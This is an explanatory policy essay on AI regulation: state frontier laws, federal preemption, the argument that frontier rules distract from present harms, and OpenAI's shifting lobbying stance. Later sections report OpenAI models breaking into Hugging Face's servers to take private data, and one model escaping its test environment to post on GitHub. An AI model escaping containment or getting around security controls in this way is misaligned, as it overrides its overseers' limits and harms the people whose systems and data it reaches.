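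The Commission's main explanation was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. Industry had also wanted a delay. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The request covered both the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk uses, so they were not offering to accept one set of rules in exchange for relief from the other.

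The rules for models could have contributed indirectly, by taking up staff time. The Commission spent much of 2024 and 2025 preparing a code of practice for model developers, and its staff might otherwise have written guidance on high-risk uses. But that wouldn't explain why the standards were late, since the Commission doesn't write them. The original act already put the rules for models first, so the order of the two deadlines isn't evidence of a change in priorities.

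### Could a federal frontier law cancel state laws?

Federal preemption could crowd out state laws on present-day harms even if frontier bills didn't compete with them for attention or time. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also choose to displace other state laws, including ones on subjects the federal act doesn't regulate. For example, an act could place duties on five frontier developers and, in a separate clause, forbid states to regulate AI in hiring.

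The clause's effect therefore depends on how Congress words it. The table applies three possible wordings to three California laws. Courts would have to decide the close cases.

| States may not regulate... | SB 53 (catastrophic risk) | Adam's Law (children and chatbots) | SB 947 (automated firing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Falls | Survives | Survives |
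| the development of AI models | Falls | Uncertain, since a company could argue that rules on a chatbot's answers dictate how to build it | Probably survives, since it regulates employers |
| AI systems or automated decisions | Falls | Falls | Falls |

SB 53's own clause overriding city and county rules is of the narrow kind.

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium of the broadest kind. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. Republican senators worked on a version that used federal broadband money as leverage, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium would have blocked deepfake and chatbot laws as well as frontier laws, with some exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology.

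The preemption clause came with no federal frontier rules, so it is not an example of frontier rules displacing other rules. Its supporters wanted less state regulation of every kind. But it showed how much state law a single clause could erase, and supporters of preemption have since looked for something to offer in return. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would replace state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that by June, Congress was beginning to debate a bipartisan frontier law while the administration was still trying to curb state lawmaking.

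Crowding out could happen through a bargain between those two projects. Supporters of frontier rules want federal oversight of catastrophic risk, and many companies want relief from state laws. Congress could give both sides what they want most by passing duties for frontier developers together with a broad preemption clause. People rejected by a hiring algorithm and parents whose children use chatbots would then lose their state's protection and gain nothing from the new duties. Hayden writes that technology lobbyists have sought the broadest preemption they could get, and that earlier attempts would very likely have overridden existing state rules on social media as well.

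Trade groups still describe the problem broadly. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association called for "a consistent national approach" (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). It complains of inconsistent state laws on chatbots, children's safety, watermarks and digital replicas of real people, as well as on frontier audits. A federal law that dealt only with catastrophic risk would leave most of that inconsistency in place, so the association would have reason to ask for a broader clause. Hayden disputes that there is much inconsistency to fix. Only 33 of the 276 laws he studied placed specific duties on developers or on organizations using AI, and only 12 states had passed any of those 33.

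The three major federal proposals of late 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in force, so they don't contain such a bargain. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would have overridden some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part.

### What the threat of preemption has already done

Since 2025, states have written AI laws under the threat of federal preemption, which may have affected those laws even though Congress hasn't enacted it. After the moratorium failed, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The order listed some subjects that federal preemption should not cover, including child safety and data centers.

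Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, though the total number of laws had fallen only from 121 to 109. States had also shifted toward child safety and data centers, which were to be exempt under the order, and toward consumer protection. Broad discrimination laws, which had no such exemption, nearly disappeared.

Brennen is cautious about the cause because child safety and data centers would have attracted attention anyway, and the 21 states that passed no new AI laws were not clearly more Republican or more dependent on broadband money than the others. Ten of those states were also still in session. Still, his figures suggest that the administration influenced which present-day harms legislators took up, and there is no comparable evidence that frontier bills did.

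The same federal pressure may have helped frontier laws pass. Brennen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the push for a moratorium appeared to have "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including New York's RAISE Act. That overstates its effect on the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced in March 2025, two months before the House voted on the moratorium. But legislators passed the act in June, during the fight over the moratorium, and some may have wanted to show that New York would not wait for Washington. If so, the same pressure led to fewer discrimination laws and more frontier laws, and someone who looked only at the totals could easily conclude, wrongly, that frontier bills had displaced discrimination bills.

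Congress could write protection for other state laws into the act. Hayden cites a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with a clause that leaves states free to enact stronger protections for children and consumers. A clause like that would probably save Adam's Law, but it might not save SB 947, because a worker fired by an algorithm is not a consumer in the usual legal sense.

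## Is regulating frontier capability a distraction?

Critics who call frontier regulation a distraction want governments to help people AI is already harming before preparing for catastrophes that may never come. They are least convincing when they claim that laws on present harms compete with laws on catastrophic risks, since unions and consumer groups have often backed both. They are more convincing about research money, expertise and enforcement staff, which are limited and which nobody has measured well. Their case also depends on separating real harms from speculative ones, which became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

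### The argument and its advocates

The distraction argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Governments, journalists and researchers have only so much attention and political effort to give to AI.
- Present-day harms are certain, while catastrophic ones are speculative.
- Frontier rules, and the debates about them, use up some of that effort.
- So frontier rules come at the expense of people whom AI is harming now.

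AI ethics researchers made this case within days of the 2023 pause letter, which had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance and workers traumatized by filtering chatbots' outputs. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

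The fullest recent version of this argument is O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025. He describes an "abandoned present" in which handheld devices time Amazon warehouse workers' movements, content moderators suffer psychological trauma, and police software sends officers to neighborhoods that "mysteriously correlate" with race. He argues that the focus on superintelligence attracts money and offers careers, so young researchers choose to study it instead of these harms. He argues that it also shapes laws, noting that President Biden's executive order mentioned discrimination and labor but placed its most forceful duties on developers of very large models.

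The point about the order is good, because a count of laws doesn't measure their strength. But the Trump administration had revoked the order by the time O'Sullivan wrote. He also cites the EU AI Act, though he concedes that it tries to regulate present harms and devotes only one section to the risks of general-purpose models.

Geoff Mulgan, who once ran the British prime minister's strategy unit, blames the industry more directly. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, lists seven moves that he says technology companies use to avoid regulation:

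- distract, by funding ethics centers and safety work in place of legislation;
- amplify, by issuing vague statements about existential risk that fill the news;
- mystify, by describing AI as something close to magic;
- feint, by calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private;
- co-opt, by getting their own people into key positions;
- threaten, by warning that investment will go to other countries;
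- block, by opposing any public institution strong enough to challenge them.

Mulgan published the list on August 20, 2026. The next day, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This was either a counterexample or another attempt to divert attention.

These writers object more to the talk of catastrophe than to laws on frontier models. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it, which would be far stricter than SB 53. Mulgan objects to companies offering safety research as a substitute for law, so a binding law with compulsory audits, like the one in Illinois, is closer to what he wants than to what he criticizes.

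*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) comes closer to criticizing the laws. It argues that stories of catastrophe hide conflicts over electricity, water, labor and copyright, and that they can also support licensing and computing thresholds that favor the largest companies. It adds that whether such rules favor those companies depends on how lawmakers design them.

### Does frontier regulation use up effort?

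The most careful test of the argument is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed it from editorials, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present-day harms.

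The philosophers concluded that the causal claims about distraction were "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. As for politicians, Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047.

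Their point about executives is convincing, but their point about politicians is weaker, because both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins and Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Much of their other evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Critics also have a reason to check their reasoning, though not to assume it is wrong, because Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

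Swoboda and colleagues also concede that concern about existential risk could cause "some" distraction. For example, a company worried about bias might work on removing prejudiced material from its training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work useless. They don't estimate how much distraction occurs, so their analysis can't rule out a significant amount.

The critics' best reply is that distraction happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and unless its budget grows, a government that hires 50 engineers to test frontier models can pay 50 fewer people to investigate hiring software.

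That reply needs evidence about where the money would otherwise have gone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI catastrophe would strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health and climate change, as well as on AI's immediate harms. A donor who lost interest in AI catastrophe might therefore fund malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms.

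AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely engage with each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. They had a language model score how seriously each paper dealt with the other field, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning the papers did not seriously engage with the tensions between the fields. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, and ethics papers were about four times as likely to do so as safety papers.

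These results suggest that most researchers weren't neglecting one subject to argue about the other. They don't show whether the fields compete for money or students. They also can't show whether one field has grown at the other's expense, because the samples were nearly equal in size by design.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

Even if frontier rules do take effort away from other laws, that could be the right choice if the catastrophe were likely enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that faulty hiring and lending systems cost the people they wrongly reject $200 million every year, and that a frontier model might one day cause $100 billion of damage. On average, the possible disaster would cost more only if its annual probability were above 0.2%.

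| Annual chance of the $100 billion disaster | Average loss per year | Compared with the certain $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $20 million | One tenth |
| 0.2% | $200 million | Equal |
| 1% | $1 billion | 5 times |
| 5% | $5 billion | 25 times |

A chance of 0.2% a year is about 2% per decade. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a technology this new. If the risk stayed constant, a regulator would need about 1,500 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that it was below 0.2%. At the same confidence, the four years since ChatGPT's release would rule out only an annual risk above roughly 53%. But the risk changes as companies release more capable models, so even a long safe record might be weak evidence about the next model.

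Experts' estimates fall both above and below the break-even figure. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or just over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is five times the break-even figure, and the disaster would be far worse than the one used to calculate it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people overstate such risks and that developers can manage them step by step.

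People like these might still disagree if they had more facts about today's models. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They disagreed mainly in their forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed about the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, but their disagreements suggest that the ranking depends on forecasts that current evidence can't settle.

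In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" to describe the problem of deciding when to regulate. Lawmakers may adopt rules that turn out to be useless if they act early, but it may be too late to act if they wait.

The size of the disaster is also a guess. The break-even chance rises to 20% a year if the damage is $1 billion, the property threshold in SB 53, and falls to 0.002% if it is $10 trillion. Anyone can therefore win this argument by assuming a big enough disaster, which is one reason critics distrust it.

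The calculation so far also compares harms, but legislators have to choose between laws. Suppose that a law on hiring and lending systems would prevent 30% of the losses that are certain, or $60 million a year, and that a frontier law would cut the chance of disaster by a twentieth. The frontier law would then do more good only if the original chance were above 1.2%, six times the earlier figure. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and nobody knows how much it reduces any risk.

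Expected losses leave out some considerations. A $200 million loss may do more harm to job applicants with no savings than to insured companies. Discrimination is also wrong, and often illegal, however small the financial loss. On the other hand, a court can award back pay to someone whom an employer wrongly rejected, but nobody can bring back people killed by a pandemic or reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. So even when the expected losses are equal, people can reasonably disagree about whether to put frontier rules first, depending on how much weight they give to irreversible harm and to fairness.

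### Where the two agendas share tools

Incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection and liability can help regulate frontier capability and address other harms from AI, so legislators don't always have to choose between the two. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, and California's Adam's Law requires them for children's chatbots. Both Adam's Law and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, include liability provisions.

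Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study auditing, transparency and weak governance. But on governance, ethics researchers mostly want to hold someone accountable for harm, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable.

Tools such as whistleblower protections and incident reports help people harmed by AI now only if the law covers those harms. An engineer who discovers that a chatbot encourages self-harm would probably fall outside SB 53's whistleblower rules and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of existing law. SB 53's incident reporting system has the same limit. The Office of Emergency Services could in principle use it to collect reports of chatbots harming children, but the legislature would have to instruct the office to do so.

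Auditors would also need different skills, and a state that builds up expertise in one kind of audit doesn't automatically gain it in the other. An auditor looking for bias in hiring software needs records of whom employers rejected, broken down by race and sex. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and access to the model before its release.

The ethics and safety agendas differ on discrimination, labor and copyright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the ethics papers used words about racial disparity, injustice and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while only the safety papers used words about catastrophic risk. They also found that work on labor conditions was far more common in the ethics papers.

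Frontier rules and laws against other AI harms differ for practical reasons. A landlord can discriminate with a simple program that needs a tiny fraction of the computing power in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. A warehouse worker held to an exhausting pace by software needs bargaining power or limits on the employer, which a safer model would not provide. Writers and musicians want a say, and often payment, when companies train models on their work, but a model trained entirely on licensed books could still help someone build a weapon. Time that legislators spend on frontier rules is probably lost to these people. The distraction argument fits them much better than children who use chatbots, who can benefit from some of the same regulatory tools.

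### Which labor and civil-rights groups backed frontier bills?

Many groups that represent workers and consumers supported SB 53, and they should have noticed if frontier bills were displacing other protections. The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Iron Workers. It also includes Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and TechEquity, which sponsored AB 1018, a failed bill on discrimination. All the opponents the committee listed were business groups.

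Unions may have had another reason to support SB 53. The bill set up a 14-member group to plan a public computing cluster and reserved three seats for labor organizations.

Civil-rights groups were less visible. None of the large national organizations, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, appears on the list, and the closest are smaller groups such as Rights4Girls, which works against the sexual exploitation of girls. In New York, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and another advocacy group, ParentsTogether, organized a letter supporting the RAISE Act, which more than 150 parents signed.

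National civil-rights groups joined AI safety groups on related issues in 2026. In the spring, 40 organizations asked Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*). In June, a larger coalition opposed a draft frontier law that would have limited state regulation (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

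| Position | Labor | Civil-rights and consumer groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, 2025 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Iron Workers | Common Sense Media, TechEquity, Rights4Girls | Encode, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Workers' letter, spring 2026 | AFL-CIO, SEIU, American Federation of Teachers | Leadership Conference, National Women's Law Center | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
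| Letter against the federal draft, June 2026 | AFSCME, SEIU, American Federation of Teachers | UnidosUS, National Action Network, TechEquity | Alliance for Secure AI |

This is good evidence that many advocates for workers and consumers didn't see frontier bills as rivals to their own. But adding a name to a list takes little effort. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported SB 53 but sponsored bills on AI at work, and sponsoring a bill takes much more effort than supporting one. It declared victory when Newsom signed those bills on September 30, 2026 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Unions evidently put their own agenda first, and supporting a frontier law didn't stop them from getting their own bills signed.

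The June letter describes a case in which frontier rules could have left other people with less protection. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, included federal transparency duties for frontier developers and a three-year ban on state rules about how companies develop AI. Its supporters said states could still regulate how people use AI. Demand Progress and the other signers replied that this distinction "falls apart", because a developer mainly stops a model from doing something dangerous by training it differently. They said this is true of helping with bioweapons, producing images of child abuse and denying loans on the basis of race, so companies could challenge almost any state rule as a rule about development.

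The signers overstate this a little, since a bank can stop using a biased model without anyone retraining it. Their argument is stronger for chatbots. Critics of AB 1064, California's vetoed chatbot bill, had already complained that companies would have to change how they trained their models. The signers blamed the ban, not the frontier rules, and thought some of the draft's provisions were worth passing separately.

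### When frontier models cause present-day harm

Mitchell was working at Hugging Face in 2023 when she complained about people who ignored active harms. Three years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private data. A rule that makes developers contain their tests or report such break-ins protects people against a present-day harm, and it also addresses a small version of the loss of control that some people have warned about.

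Some groups that mainly work on other issues changed their emphasis afterward. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said in September that warnings of rogue AI were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. That month, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen joined AI safety groups in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They also said stronger protections for children who use chatbots deserved Congress's attention.

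The letter argues that the summer's events should have made clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which is more than the incidents support. The break-ins showed that companies could lose track of what their models were doing, but not how likely a $100 billion disaster is, let alone extinction. Someone who before July put the chance at 0.1% a year should probably put it higher now, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much higher.

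The distraction argument has lost force against frontier rules such as incident reporting, because there are now incidents to report. It still has force against rules such as a cap on AI that designs its own successors. That cap guards against something that hasn't happened, so critics can fairly ask what else legislators could do with their time.

The competition for effort may also increase after a law passes. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and the same office enforces the state's civil-rights and consumer laws. Demand Progress and its allies warn that an attorney general with a limited budget will hesitate to sue some of the world's richest companies. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and unless the office gets more money, the lawyers on that case won't be available for one about biased hiring software.

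## How did OpenAI's position change?

OpenAI opposed California's first frontier bill in 2024 because it wanted Washington, rather than the states, to regulate frontier models. By June 2026 it supported the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and in August it asked California to make its law stricter. Its position on state frontier laws clearly changed, but the change is less clear for SB 53, because the letter usually cited as evidence of OpenAI's opposition doesn't mention the bill. OpenAI has always preferred federal rules, but it has changed its mind about whether those rules should be compulsory.

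### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 is best known for his proposal to license the most capable models. Axios noted in 2025 that he also asked for independent audits. A licensing agency could have stopped a company from going ahead with a model, but SB 53 doesn't give California that power.

A month after the testimony, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, then still a draft. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, the company argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The classification mattered because the act imposes some of its heaviest duties on high-risk systems.

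OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman testified, so the paper does not show the company turning against strict rules it had asked for. The two requests were also compatible, since the paper concerned a model that OpenAI was already selling and Altman wanted licenses for the most powerful models. But senators who heard him would not have known that his company had been asking for lighter rules elsewhere.

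### The letter against SB 1047

On August 21, 2024, a week before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to state the company's opposition to the bill. The subject line of the letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), ends with "OPPOSE".

Kwon objected mainly to a state doing the regulating. He wrote that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was a national security matter, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with it. He argued that state programs would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill could slow progress and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

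Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols that developers would have to write and the new state board, but objected only that state officials would be in charge of them. He didn't say that the protocols would be too costly or that the board would have too much power, and he supported the bill's focus on safe development. His argument would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models, however mild. That makes the letter a useful baseline for OpenAI's later statements about the state laws SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

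Kwon did suggest that states write laws on hiring bias and deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants. He also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would give congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. The others dealt with researchers' access to AI resources and education. As he described them, none of the three would have required AI developers to do anything.

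### The request for preemption in March 2025

Early in President Trump's second term, OpenAI asked for a much lighter federal role than Altman had proposed. In a March 2025 memo to the White House, the company requested preemption of state AI laws, along with changes to export rules, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure and more government use of AI.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the plan to Axios. Companies could volunteer to have their models tested at a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In exchange, they would get protection from liability under dozens of state AI laws. Lehane said that views of AI had shifted around the world and that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". He added that companies like his had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing their products.

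This was a change from 2023, when Altman wanted an agency that could refuse a company permission. Lehane wanted voluntary tests, with a reward for companies that took part. The memo also seems to have gone further than Kwon's letter. Kwon had been happy for states to regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring, but the memo's request for preemption, at least as Axios summarized it, covered all state AI laws.

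### What did OpenAI say about SB 53 before it passed?

Wiener added transparency duties for frontier developers to SB 53 in July 2025. On August 11, while the bill was in the Assembly, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a way to satisfy California's rules without following them directly. He wanted the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had done either of two things:

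- signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models;
- entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that replaced the AI Safety Institute. If Newsom had agreed, OpenAI would apparently have met California's requirements before legislators finished writing them.

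Lehane referred to requirements "being contemplated in California", which he said were similar to those in the European code, but he did not name SB 53. He warned most sharply that the state might create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". OpenAI said in a post the next day that CEQA, a 1970 law, had made it much harder to build housing in California. OpenAI did not name SB 53 in the post either, but complained about the roughly 1,000 AI bills it said were moving through state legislatures that year.

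The legislature's papers don't list OpenAI among the bill's main opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opposed in its summaries from July and September 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. OpenAI is a member of one of those groups, TechNet, although members don't necessarily share a trade group's position. Anthropic, by contrast, formally supported the bill.

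Journalists have described this episode in different ways. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, published just after the bill passed, was the most accurate. It reported that OpenAI had signaled opposition to the regulations California was pursuing "without specifically naming SB 53". A year later, The Next Web called SB 53 a law that OpenAI "once fought". In South Korea, 김 (2026) reported in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* that Lehane had told Newsom to enact no AI regulation that could drive start-ups out of California. Lehane had put it more mildly, encouraging the state to keep supporting small developers so that they would not face problems such as "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". Legislators were already moving toward his position on this point, as the Assembly committee had proposed in July to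 exempt smaller companies.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by nomadsvagabonds, argues more harshly that the proposal "directly targets the core mechanisms" of bills like SB 53. That description is fair, because if any developer could meet SB 53's duties by signing a voluntary agreement with someone else, the law would have had few companies left to regulate. A company that asks for such an exemption hasn't accepted the bill, even if it hasn't said that it opposes it.

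The bill that reached Newsom did not include Lehane's exemption. Under the final act, companies can follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only in place of the act's incident reports. Neither a European code nor a voluntary agreement with a federal agency would qualify.

OpenAI now describes its record more simply. In April 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". He didn't say when that support began, so a reader could assume it came before the vote. OpenAI may have been more helpful in private, but in its public letter it asked for permission to comply with something else.

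### Copyright, chatbots and the Illinois liability bill

After SB 53 became law, OpenAI continued to resist some other state rules. On December 8, 2025, its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged a panel of California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a model's training data. He pointed to OpenAI's contracts with news organizations as evidence that companies and copyright holders were already cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

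OpenAI also announced a California ballot initiative on companion chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, the chatbot law that Newsom signed in 2025, said he was "disgusted". In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, published by his office, he argued that the initiative would write his law's protections into the state constitution, making them "exceptionally difficult to modify or strengthen". This is an opponent's account of the initiative, but California's legislators do need voters' approval to amend the constitution.

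By the following summer, OpenAI was backing the kind of change that Padilla had accused it of trying to prevent. Padilla co-wrote SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which made SB 243 stricter. OpenAI told Newsom in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), dated August 28, that it "strongly supports" the bill, and praised the legislators' "tireless work". Forlini saw the negotiations over this law as a sign of a new strategy at OpenAI.

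OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits. A legislator introduced it on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, and OpenAI's support was public by mid-April. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, a frontier developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This included cases where the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, the developer had to have a public safety plan and must not have caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". The bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

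Under the bill, a developer could have more protection in a larger disaster than in a smaller one. Suppose a company carelessly skips a safety test, and its model then helps a terrorist release a pathogen that kills 500 people. Carelessness is usually a lesser fault than recklessness, so the victims' families could probably recover nothing from the company. If the pathogen had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, the bill's protection would not have applied, and the families could have sued under ordinary law.

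Legal scholars who spoke to Munis thought this was a very weak standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said courts typically don't consider the defendant's state of mind in cases involving highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little. Weil was not a neutral observer, since he has helped legislators in two other states write bills that would increase developers' liability, but Lior made much the same point.

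OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Its spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation, and hoped that state laws would "inform a national framework". This was already a departure from Kwon's letter, in which he had asked for federal policies "rather than state ones". But the bill would have reduced developers' exposure to lawsuits, so OpenAI's support for it isn't evidence that the company had come to accept stricter state regulation.

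### SB 315 and "reverse federalism"

That evidence appeared about seven weeks after Munis's article, when OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on June 3, 2026, that supported state efforts to align around SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. By then, SB 53 was in force and Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. Governor JB Pritzker didn't sign SB 315 until July 6, so OpenAI publicly supported the bill about a month before it became law.

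SB 315 differs greatly from SB 3444 because it includes compulsory audits and fines. In the agenda, OpenAI praised the three state laws for "enforceable accountability", which SB 3444's safety plan lacked. The agenda didn't mention SB 3444, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had stopped supporting that bill or was willing to support both.

OpenAI calls its approach to these laws "reverse federalism", in which states first adopt similar safeguards that together become, in Lehane's words, "a de facto national baseline that Congress can ultimately codify". Lehane added that making the laws match should not mean freezing them. Pritzker had a similar sequence in mind when he signed SB 315. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the law was part of a state-led push for a national framework, and that Pritzker blamed "special interests"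 for Congress's failure to pass something similar.

In its June agenda, OpenAI also supported preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The company therefore wants states to pass these laws now and Congress to replace them later. These positions are consistent, but they matter to legislators who count on OpenAI's support for a state law, because the company wants that law to be temporary.

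In March 2025, OpenAI wanted preemption alongside voluntary testing, and it did not limit the request to laws about frontier models. In June 2026, it limited preemption to frontier safety and made it conditional on a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, create a system of independent assessors and track progress toward recursive self-improvement. Preemption that narrow would override SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but would probably leave laws on chatbots and automated hiring in place. However, OpenAI didn't define "comprehensive", so Congress could pass a weak framework and call it comprehensive.

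### The request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the company's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). 김 reports that the team also said OpenAI supported the law. In the same period, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a large donor to a super PAC that wanted federal rules instead of differing state ones.

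OpenAI asked for two changes, according to The Next Web. Developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model couldn't get around the developer's own security controls.

OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could both bypass an outside organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would count, but a separate case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub probably would not, unless the model had also broken into someone's systems.

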